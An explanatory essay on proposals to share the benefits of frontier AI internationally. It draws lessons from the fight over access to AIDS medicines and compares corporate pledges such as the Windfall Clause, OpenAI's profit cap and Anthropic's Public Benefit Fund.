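# Sharing the benefits of frontier AI: lessons from the fight over access to medicines

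## Why medicines are compared with advanced AI

International AI benefit sharing refers to proposals for sharing some of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence with people outside the companies and countries that build it. Researchers and officials who write about it often cite examples from global health, where governments, charities, activists and drug companies have argued since the late 1990s over how to get patented medicines to people who cannot afford them. Those efforts led to working arrangements with measurable results, which AI policy mostly lacks so far.

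### Patents and the price of a pill

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period. In exchange, the applicant must publish the details of the invention, so that others can study it immediately and copy it once the patent expires. A patent does not give its owner permission to sell the invention. As the World Trade Organization explains in its fact sheet *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006), a company with a patent on a drug must still get the drug through testing and approval before selling it.

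The usual argument for patents on medicines is that developing a drug and proving that it works can cost an enormous amount, while making more of it usually costs very little. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a firm spends $1 billion on development and that a year's supply for one patient then costs $50 to make. That $50 is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit once somebody has paid for development. If a million people each buy one year's supply while the patent lasts, the firm must charge $1,050 to break even. A rival that skipped the research could charge $60 and still make a profit, and a firm that foresaw this might never develop the drug. The patent keeps rivals out for a while so that the firm can recover what it spent.

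But the price isn't tied to the cost of the research. The owner charges whatever brings in the most money, which depends on what buyers, or their insurers and governments, can pay. If the price is above $200, a patient who can afford only $200 goes without a drug that costs $50 to make. The firm gains nothing from this unless a cheap sale in one place would lower its price in another. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that in South Africa around 2001, the branded AIDS drug stavudine cost 34 times as much as the generic, a copy made by another firm. The patent kept the generic off the market.

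Many governments once considered this a bad bargain for medicines. Half of the 98 countries in the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty before the 1990s, refused to patent medicines as products. Not all of them were poor. Italy and Sweden began granting such patents only in 1978, and Spain in 1992, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. Some countries granted patents on the manufacturing process but not the drug itself, so a rival could sell the same molecule if it found another way to make it.

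The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) ended most of this variety. It came into force in 1995 as one of the treaties that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires members to grant patents in every field of technology, on both products and processes, for at least 20 years from the filing date. A country could not join the WTO without accepting TRIPS, and a member that broke the rules faced complaints through the WTO's dispute procedure.

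TRIPS gave poorer countries extra time to comply. Developing countries generally had until 2000, and those that did not yet patent medicines had until 2005. In 2015, WTO members extended the medicines exemption for the least-developed countries, the poorest group, until January 2033, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported in *WTO Exempts Poorest Countries From Patent Requirements* (2015). Countries that used the delay to 2005 had to accept patent applications from 1995 onwards and store them in a "mailbox", so that the filing date would still count when the law changed. The WTO lists thirteen members that set one up, among them Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and India. India's delay also mattered to other countries, because until 2005 its manufacturers could lawfully copy new drugs and sell them to countries with no drug factories of their own. TRIPS also let governments issue compulsory licences,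 which give permission to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for payment.

### The AIDS treatment crisis

AIDS turned this from a matter for trade lawyers into a public dispute. Triple therapy, a combination of antiretroviral drugs that hold the virus in check, became available in rich countries in late 1996 and made HIV infection a manageable illness. But most people with HIV lived elsewhere, and the drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. Around 2000, only one in a thousand Africans living with HIV was taking them. Many serious people thought this could not change. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recalls that United Nations agencies, academics and major donors argued for spending the money on prevention instead. A few years later, the World Health Organization (WHO) still estimated that only 300,000 people were getting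 antiretrovirals out of 6 million who could have benefited immediately, according to *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*. Treatment then expanded because of activists' campaigns, new donor money and a collapse in prices once generic makers competed. By December 2006, the WHO counted 2 million people on treatment in developing countries, which *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* compares with 7.1 million in need. By about 2010, the number treated had passed five million.

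The United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS) estimates in *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) that the number of people on treatment worldwide has continued to grow, from 7.6 million in 2010 to 32.1 million at the end of 2025. That is 78% of the 41.0 million people living with the virus. About 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, down from a peak of 2.1 million in 2004. The peak came roughly eight years after effective treatment had reached patients in rich countries, so AIDS treatment is an example of sharing that succeeded, but late.

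### Frontier models and how people reach them

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or producing images. Training adjusts the model's "weights", the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier AI means the most capable such models at a given time. Because that boundary moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

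Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This covers data, specialised staff and compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. It also cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

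Few organisations can pay such sums. The best-known frontier developers, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and Chinese companies follow closely. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of a yearly survey of the field. The chips are even more concentrated. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems.

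People outside these companies can use a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users send it requests through an application such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software use the model. The host can charge for each request, watch for misuse and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot take them back afterwards. Fully open-source releases, which also include such things as the training code, are rare. According to Fudan University's summary of the same Stanford survey, 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were fully open-source. However people use a model, every answer requires some compute that somebody has to pay for, and this running cost is AI's closest equivalent to the cost of making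 one more pill.

### What AI benefit sharing means

The fullest map of the proposals comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define the subject as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". The definition is broad enough to cover a charity's grant, a company's discount and a treaty between states. They sort the options by what changes hands:

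1. Development resources: compute, data, technical talent, and information about how to train models. Several states might pool money for a shared computing centre, as European governments did for particle physics at CERN, or a donor might pay the cloud bills of developers in poor countries.
2. Access to AI systems: cheaper or free use of applications and APIs, open models, government subsidies, or lower prices in poorer places.
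3. Financial proceeds: a share of AI companies' profits, or of the tax revenue that AI brings in, paid to people or governments elsewhere.

Sharing resources lets a country build AI systems for its own languages and problems, but chips and engineers are each of little use without the other. Sharing access to AI spares the recipient the cost of development, but people need electricity, a device and a connection to use it, and in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. Money is the most flexible, since the recipient can spend it on clinics or roads as easily as on AI, but it gives the recipient no more say over the technology.

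Dennis and colleagues find three motives in the calls for sharing the benefits of frontier AI. The first is inclusive economic growth. AI could raise incomes and improve services in low- and middle-income countries, but it could also hurt these countries if it automates the labour-intensive work in which they now have an advantage. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, as a leading state may share to win allies, open markets for its companies, or persuade others to accept common safety rules.

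These motives can conflict within a single scheme. For example, a government might offer a poorer country cheap hosted access to a frontier model on the condition that the country buys cloud services only from the donor's companies. The offer may help the recipient's economy grow, but it would undermine the country's self-determination by making it depend on a supplier that can raise the price or switch off the service. The donor may be offering the deal to create that dependence. Whether a benefit-sharing commitment "worked" therefore depends on which motive it was meant to serve. This applies to commitments ranging from detailed schemes to a sentence in a company's charter.

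### The comparison as an argument

Writers on AI usually borrow from medicine one piece at a time. Dennis and colleagues point to the donor subsidies that pay for vaccines in poorer countries, and to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, as possible models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) appeals to the disclosure rules that help generic drug makers in the United States when it proposes that AI companies publish small versions of their best models. Behind these borrowings lies a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

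1. High fixed cost. The first working version of the product costs a great deal, and developers will pay that cost only if they expect to earn it back.
2. Cheap copies. Once the product exists, supplying one more person costs little.
3. Concentrated ownership. A few firms in a few countries decide who gets the product and at what price.
4. Large need elsewhere. Many of the people who would gain most live where they cannot pay that price.
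5. Transfer. The arrangements that got medicines to such people worked because of these four features, and would work for another product that shared them.

The first four premises imply that many people go without something that others could supply to them cheaply, and perhaps at little loss to the developer. The fifth is needed to conclude that medicines and AI share a remedy as well as a problem. The argument depends mostly on this fifth premise, but people who draw the comparison seldom state it.

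High fixed cost is the least doubtful premise for AI, because training frontier models is expensive. But a good drug can sell for as long as its patent lasts, while a frontier developer has to pay for a new model every year or so to stay at the frontier. So even if everyone agrees on how much training costs, how much sharing a developer could afford is an open question.

A file of model weights costs almost nothing to duplicate, but running the model well is harder. The United Nations University warns in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an openly licensed system can stay out of reach for most people because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise are elsewhere. However, *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap. The premise that copies are cheap needs evidence about the cost of serving people in poor countries, and about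 whether a cheap older model would meet their needs.

Companies may control frontier AI in a different way from medicines. A drug patent is a legal right over a published invention, and the government that granted it can make exceptions. Frontier developers rely much more on secrecy and on keeping the model in their own data centres. Secrecy can last a very long time. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, kept the obstetric forceps to themselves for more than three generations while women and infants died in difficult births. If control over AI is more like the Chamberlens' than a drug company's, measures designed to loosen patents may have little effect on it.

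The need for AI is real but harder to measure than the need for AIDS drugs was. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at no less than a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But free versions of several leading systems were available in most of the world, so the market may provide some of the needed access on its own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, including AI. However, they treat medicines as the clearest case of a need urgent enough to override an owner's exclusive control, and they concede that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet meet that test. People who cannot get the newest model can often use an older one, while people with HIV who cannot get antiretrovirals will probably die of AIDS.

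The transfer premise remains, and assessing it requires a close look at what each arrangement in global health delivered and depended on. Campaigners, Indian factories, donor money and changes in trade law all affected AIDS treatment within a few years of one another, so a mechanism that worked alongside the others might fail on its own. The premise also leaves out the risk of misuse. Cheap antiretrovirals that reached unintended buyers cost a drug company some sales. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a government asked to share frontier models has a security reason to refuse, regardless of price.

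## What AI companies and governments have promised so far

A share of a company's profits carries no comparable security risk, because the recipient gets money and the model stays where it is. The most specific benefit-sharing commitments in AI so far are of this kind. Companies and politicians, most of them American, have proposed giving away profits, shares in AI companies, or the income from those shares. The promises vary a lot in form. One was a company's actual ownership structure for six years, while another is a few paragraphs in a policy paper. Six questions help to compare them:

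1. What has to happen before anyone owes anything?
2. How much do they then owe?
3. Who receives it?
4. Who decides how to spend it?
5. Who, other than the promiser, can go to court if the money doesn't arrive?
6. Who can cancel the promise or rewrite it?

The last two matter most because of timing. A company usually makes such a promise while it is young, when a tenth of its future profits is worth little and the promise helps it recruit. It has to pay years later, when that tenth may be worth billions and other people may be in charge. A commitment is credible if whoever made it will still have reason to keep it then, or if somebody else can enforce it.

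### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020) contains the most detailed proposal, a clause in which a company pledges in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked on the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. OpenAI was among the funders, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address for correspondence. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause.

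A profit that looks enormous today might look ordinary after decades of fast growth. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore measure profits against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. They treat 1% of GWP as a rough threshold for a windfall, and they found no company in history that had reached it. Their illustrative scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar figures below assume a GWP of $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

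| Annual profits as a share of GWP | In dollars | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP), or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% on the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% on the remaining $1,200 billion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion a year, or 0.209% of GWP and a little over 10% of the company's profits.

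Anthropic's profit is far below the lowest threshold, the $120 billion at which the first payment falls due. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. That makes about $1.8 billion of operating profit in the quarter, or $7.4 billion a year at that rate, about a sixteenth of the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues use income before tax instead, and by that measure Anthropic would look even further away. It booked a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 because the rise in its share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued.

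The gap could close fast, though. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in that quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. If that pace held for a year and the margin rose to 40%, Anthropic would be earning at about the threshold rate. OpenAI is still private and publishes no regular accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is already above the threshold. It earned about $130 billion after tax in 2025, mostly from advertising. The illustrative scale counts all of a company's profits, not just those from AI, so Alphabet would owe money, but only a few hundred million dollars.

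A company with profits of $1.2 trillion, or 1% of GWP, would owe just $10.8 billion. Large payments begin only above that level, so the clause would raise almost nothing from today's AI industry, even though investors already value single companies at more than a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues see promise in a version based on a company's market value. Managers have many ways to make profits look small, but they would find it hard to push the share price down without angering shareholders. However, under this version a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

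The brackets were chosen to meet six criteria, some of which are in tension. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a company owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, and it should be large enough to matter for the problems behind the clause, chiefly unemployment and extreme inequality. A company should always keep more money when it earns more, and it should not fall behind rivals that never signed. Finally, a signatory should start paying small sums well before any windfall, which is the reason for the odd 1% bracket. Early payments give the distributor, the body that receives and spends the money, some practice while little is at stake. They also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

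The distributor also matters for enforcement, since it would be the other party to the contract and could sue. A company might still try to avoid its obligation by booking profits in a subsidiary, but a well-drafted clause can prevent this by covering the whole corporate group. The company might also sell its AI business to a firm that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to have found every loophole, but they argue that the company would gain nothing from such a sale, because the sale price would count as profit and be subject to the clause.

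#### Whether directors may sign it

American directors must act in the best interests of their corporation, so it is unclear whether they may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues examine the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Courts there defer heavily to directors' business judgement and accept that a gift can serve the company by earning goodwill. But the gift must be "reasonable", and judges have looked to the federal tax code for guidance, which caps a corporation's deductible gifts at 10% of its taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, one side valued a company's gift to a museum at 7% of its net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

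A triggered windfall clause would exceed that guide. It takes about 10% of a company's profits when they equal 2% of GWP, and about 16% when they equal 5%. The authors argue that a court should value the promise on the day the company makes it, when a windfall is unlikely and far off. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but nobody could have known in 2005 what the options would be worth.

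"The Windfall Clause" also estimates what the promise would cost a company. In its example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. The clause would then cost it about $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives a present cost of $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. The paper discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The standard method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

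The cost estimate depends far more on the assumed 1% chance of a windfall than on the discounting. If the chance were 20%, the same method would put the cost at $13 billion, and the windfall would probably also be closer, which would raise the cost further. The legal and business arguments therefore both weaken as AI companies succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign.

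One part of the legal problem has become easier since 2020. Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives the directors a stronger legal basis for giving money away, but Delaware law doesn't let the intended beneficiaries sue if the directors give nothing.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, concedes that taxing the windfall might be better overall, and suggests that the contract could give relief to a company whose combined taxes and donations became too heavy. The case for the clause is that it needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, whereas governments mostly spend taxes on their own citizens.

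### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted something close to a windfall clause, then abandoned it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment, and it limited what investors could earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the original stake. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected lower multiples for later investors.

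On paper, the profit caps did well on most of the six questions. The trigger was clear. The nonprofit was entitled to 100% of profits above the caps, twice the top rate in the Windfall Clause. The caps were part of the investors' contracts, so they didn't depend on later generosity.

The weakness of OpenAI's cap on investor returns was that it could be cancelled. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam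 Altman, had argued that the cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Those competitors were also raising money, and they offered investors uncapped shares.

Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example with invented numbers, which ignores the warrant, the investors' caps total $1 trillion. If the company pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps, because investors haven't reached them, but $130 billion from a 26% stake. If the company pays out $3 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2 trillion under the caps but only $780 billion from the stake. The nonprofit gets the same amount either way if the payout is about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI thus replaced the nonprofit's claim on nearly everything in the most extreme outcomes with a fixed share in all outcomes. The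 fixed share is probably better for charity in ordinary futures, but the cap was meant for extreme ones, where a single company captures a large part of the world's income, and in those charity would receive much less than before.

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns before any investor had reached it, so nobody had yet lost a payment. The people who might have benefited from the cap took no part in the negotiations, but state attorneys general represented their interests. They can supervise a charity's assets and take it to court for misusing them, which gives the Foundation's stake a stronger outside enforcer than most corporate pledges have. Their supervision secured a large stake for the nonprofit but did not preserve the original terms.

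So far the Foundation has paid out little compared with what it owns. At the time of the restructuring it pledged $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits. In 2026 it promised to expand its grantmaking with a $1 billion commitment, according to the Associated Press report *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). That is less than 1% of the stake's value in October 2025. American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. This comparison is only for scale, because the rule doesn't cover every kind of charity and a young foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company. OpenAI plans to offer its shares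 to the public in 2027, which should remove that obstacle.

### Proposals for a public stake

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States create a Public Wealth Fund. As Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe it, the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares. The fund would resemble a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil income.

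A fund that spends 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion to pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020, the world's sovereign wealth funds together held well over $8 trillion. The proposal is a recommendation to policymakers, so it doesn't in itself commit OpenAI to contribute anything.

Altman has also talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing equity in AI companies with the public, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. Giving shares to the US government would be quicker than setting up a new national fund, but it would make the government a part-owner of companies it has to regulate. If the Treasury's income rose with OpenAI's share price, officials would have a financial reason to regulate OpenAI less strictly, and perhaps to favor it over foreign or smaller competitors. The talks have produced no published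 terms that either side could be held to.

Senator Bernie Sanders has instead put forward a bill to obtain a public stake by law. The government would enforce such a law as it enforces taxes, so companies couldn't withdraw when it became expensive, as they can with their own promises. But the bill binds nobody until Congress passes it, and a later Congress could repeal it. The companies would probably also challenge in court any law that took shares without compensation. Even before a law passes, the prospect of a compulsory stake may give companies a reason to offer a voluntary one.

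### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic cites helping workers displaced by AI as one example, and rules out lobbying and political donations.

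Anthropic's IPO has since valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so 5% would be worth about $75 billion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. If they vote under the company's new structure, the outcome is hardly in doubt, because a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, a figure given in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

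5% is a lot for a company at this stage. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so the next year. Anthropic's design also resembles a variant of the Windfall Clause that they sketched, in which a company must issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a certain level. Shares solve the problem of a threshold set too high, because they are worth something long before the company makes large profits.

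There are two important differences from that variant. First, the board can choose whether to make the additions, whereas a windfall clause would oblige the company to make them. With a hypothetical baseline of $1 trillion, the board could add 2% at a value of $1.5 trillion, making 7% in all. It could also add nothing, and no outsider would have grounds to complain. Second, the wording doesn't make clear how the steps are calculated. The next one might come at $2 trillion, if each step is half the baseline, or at $2.25 trillion, if each step is 50% above the last.

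The other difference is that the shares stay with the company, because the fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. A donor who gives shares to an independent charity can't get them back, but a parent company normally controls what its subsidiary does with its property. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could combine different kinds of giving. Experts who spoke to Pollard and Grantham-Philips agreed that an LLC can do things a charity can't, such as make payments to individuals, but pointed out that it has no minimum payout and discloses less. This flexibility therefore comes with weak outside control. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when donated shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them the move reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future". The critic Gary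 Marcus accused the company of currying public favour while keeping control.

Anthropic has promised more details on the fund's governance in the coming months, and those details could change the assessment considerably. An independent board, a fixed payout schedule or a rule that shares can never return to the parent would each make the commitment harder to undo. Until then, the decision rests with Anthropic's own directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. This safeguard is unusual, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

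The fund is part of a larger set of promises. Anthropic counts about 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, a figure that presumably includes shares its founders and employees have promised to give away. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. These are personal promises, and whether they are binding depends on their form. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, isn't binding, whereas the Founders Pledge legally commits entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Anthropic also shares access and services on a much smaller scale through its Claude Corps programme, which pays people to work at nonprofits and gives each of at least 400 host organisations $10,000 and free use of its models.

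### The commitments compared

The table applies the six questions to each commitment. For proposals without published terms, it shows what would follow from their legal form.

| Commitment | Trigger | Amount | Recipients | Who decides on spending | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020, unsigned) | Profits above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of profits within each bracket | Humanity broadly | An outside distributor | The distributor, by suing on the contract | Both parties to the contract together |
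| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Investors reach their caps | Everything above the caps | OpenAI's nonprofit, for humanity | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit; attorneys general | OpenAI, after talks with attorneys general; it did so in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | None; it already owns the shares | About 26% of the company, plus a warrant | Causes the Foundation chooses | The Foundation's board | Attorneys general | The Foundation can change its spending plans, but must use its assets for charity |
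| Public Wealth Fund (proposed April 2026) | A government creates it | Not set | US citizens | Congress or a fund manager | Nobody yet | Whoever creates it |
| Equity for the US government (talks, 2026) | An agreement | Not set | The US public | The US government | Nobody yet | Either side can walk away |
| Sanders's bill | Congress passes it | For Congress to settle | The US public | Congress, or a body it appoints | The US government | A later Congress |
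| Anthropic's fund (October 2026) | Stockholders approve it | 5% of shares; possible 2% additions | Undecided | Anthropic | No outside party named | Probably Anthropic, unless its rules forbid it |

Two promises have the most precise terms, but nobody has signed one, and the maker of the other has cancelled it. The promises of the largest sums set the fewest conditions on how and when to spend the money. This is roughly what one would expect if companies value their freedom of action more than the money, though it may also reflect how new most of the plans are. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the strongest commitment now in force because the charity already owns the shares and an independent public authority oversees it, but its weak point is the pace of giving.

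### Americans or everyone

The founding purposes of these companies are not limited to one country. OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity. Anthropic's purpose in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published, was to develop advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The 2026 prospectus refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Yet the Public Wealth Fund, the equity talks and Sanders's bill would all direct the gains to Americans, as the OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants did. It is unclear whether Anthropic's fund would benefit people worldwide or only Americans. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has talked of people around the world sharing in the prosperity, but the announcement's main example, help for displaced workers, could easily become an American programme.

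The reasons are mostly political. American voters elect the legislators who could tax these companies or break them up, so a company that wants to avoid this has to offer those voters something. A national government also has the means to pay its citizens, such as tax records and bank details, while no comparable system covers the world. And a sum that is noticeable when shared within one country is much smaller per person when shared worldwide. Anthropic's $75 billion would provide a one-time payment of about $220 to each American, or about $9 to each person on Earth. Under the same 4% rule, a fund that paid everyone in the world $1,000 a year would need about $205 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

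But the case for sharing is in some ways stronger abroad. New technology tends to erode poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour and to favour skills they have less of, according to an economic analysis that O'Keefe and colleagues quote. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American company's model has no vote in American elections and no claim on an American wealth fund. The worker's own government may struggle to tax the company's profits. The money for equal payments of $9 a head could instead all go to clinics in the poorest countries, where it would buy much more.

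A global plan, unlike a national one, also needs a rule for dividing the money between countries. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether each state should get the same amount, whether each person should, or whether poorer countries should get more. If the $250 billion from the 2% example were divided equally among the United Nations' 193 members, each would receive $1.3 billion. That is about $130,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu, a Pacific state of some 10,000 people, and less than a dollar for every Indian. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that elected decision-makers, international organisations or a right for individuals to sue could give people some say in the matter.

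Concern about who might claim the money can also stop a company's gift. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits on uranium for the first atomic bombs. The company was worried about criticism and nationalisation, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because accepting would have drawn attention to the company's profits.

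## Overriding patents: compulsory licences and generic competition

Every AI commitment described so far needs either the company's consent or a law that no legislature has passed. Governments that wanted cheaper medicines could act without the patent holder's consent by issuing compulsory licences, which have cut prices sharply in several countries. But the largest fall in the price of AIDS drugs came from factories that didn't need a licence.

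### How a compulsory licence works

Suppose a health ministry wants a cheaper version of a drug on which a foreign company holds a patent. Article 31 of TRIPS, in the text published by the WTO, sets the conditions. In practice they come in roughly this order:

1. The firm that wants to make or import the drug asks the patent holder for a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and waits a reasonable time for an answer. A government can skip this step in a national emergency or other case of extreme urgency, when it wants the drug for public non-commercial use (such as supplying state clinics), or to correct anti-competitive behaviour.
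2. The government considers the case on its merits and grants a licence for a defined purpose and period. The patent holder can go on selling the drug, and other firms may get licences too.
3. The licensee supplies mainly the home market.
4. The patent holder receives "adequate remuneration", which takes the economic value of the licence into account.
5. The patent holder can challenge the licence and the payment before a court or another independent authority. The government may have to end the licence once the reasons for it have gone.

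A compulsory licence removes only the patent barrier. The licensee still has to know how to make the drug, have a factory, and satisfy the drug regulator. Some countries bar the regulator for several years from relying on the original company's trial results, which can make a valid licence useless.

Rich countries used this power long before the AIDS crisis. Canada granted 613 compulsory licences for medicines between 1969 and 1992, as 't Hoen and colleagues recount, and had some of the lowest drug prices in the industrialised world. The US government can use any American patent without asking, and the owner can only claim payment.

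Poorer countries were much less sure of their legal position, and a government that misjudged the rules could face a trade dispute. In 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to American offices, the United States threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Weber and Mills (2010) argue that this weakened the United States' moral authority to object when countries with millions of AIDS patients proposed overriding patents. A few weeks after the threat, at a meeting in Doha in November 2001, WTO members settled most of the legal doubt.

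WTO ministers agreed in the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) that each country may choose its own grounds for granting compulsory licences and decide what counts as an emergency, which can include AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Countries may also set their own rules on importing products that the patent holder has sold more cheaply elsewhere. The least-developed countries didn't have to grant or enforce patents on medicines until 2016, a deadline that members later extended. Much of this was already in TRIPS, which never required an emergency for a licence, but the declaration mainly made it harder for richer trading partners to claim otherwise.

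The ministers left one problem unsolved and asked for a solution by the end of 2002. A country without drug factories gained little from the right to license a local manufacturer, and Article 31 allowed factories abroad to export only a minority of what they produced under a compulsory licence.

### Indian generics and the fall in price

Most countries could get around this problem for the AIDS drugs of the time by buying from India, where copying new drugs was still legal. India's Patents Act of 1970 had ruled out product patents on medicines, which allowed a generic industry to flourish, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*.

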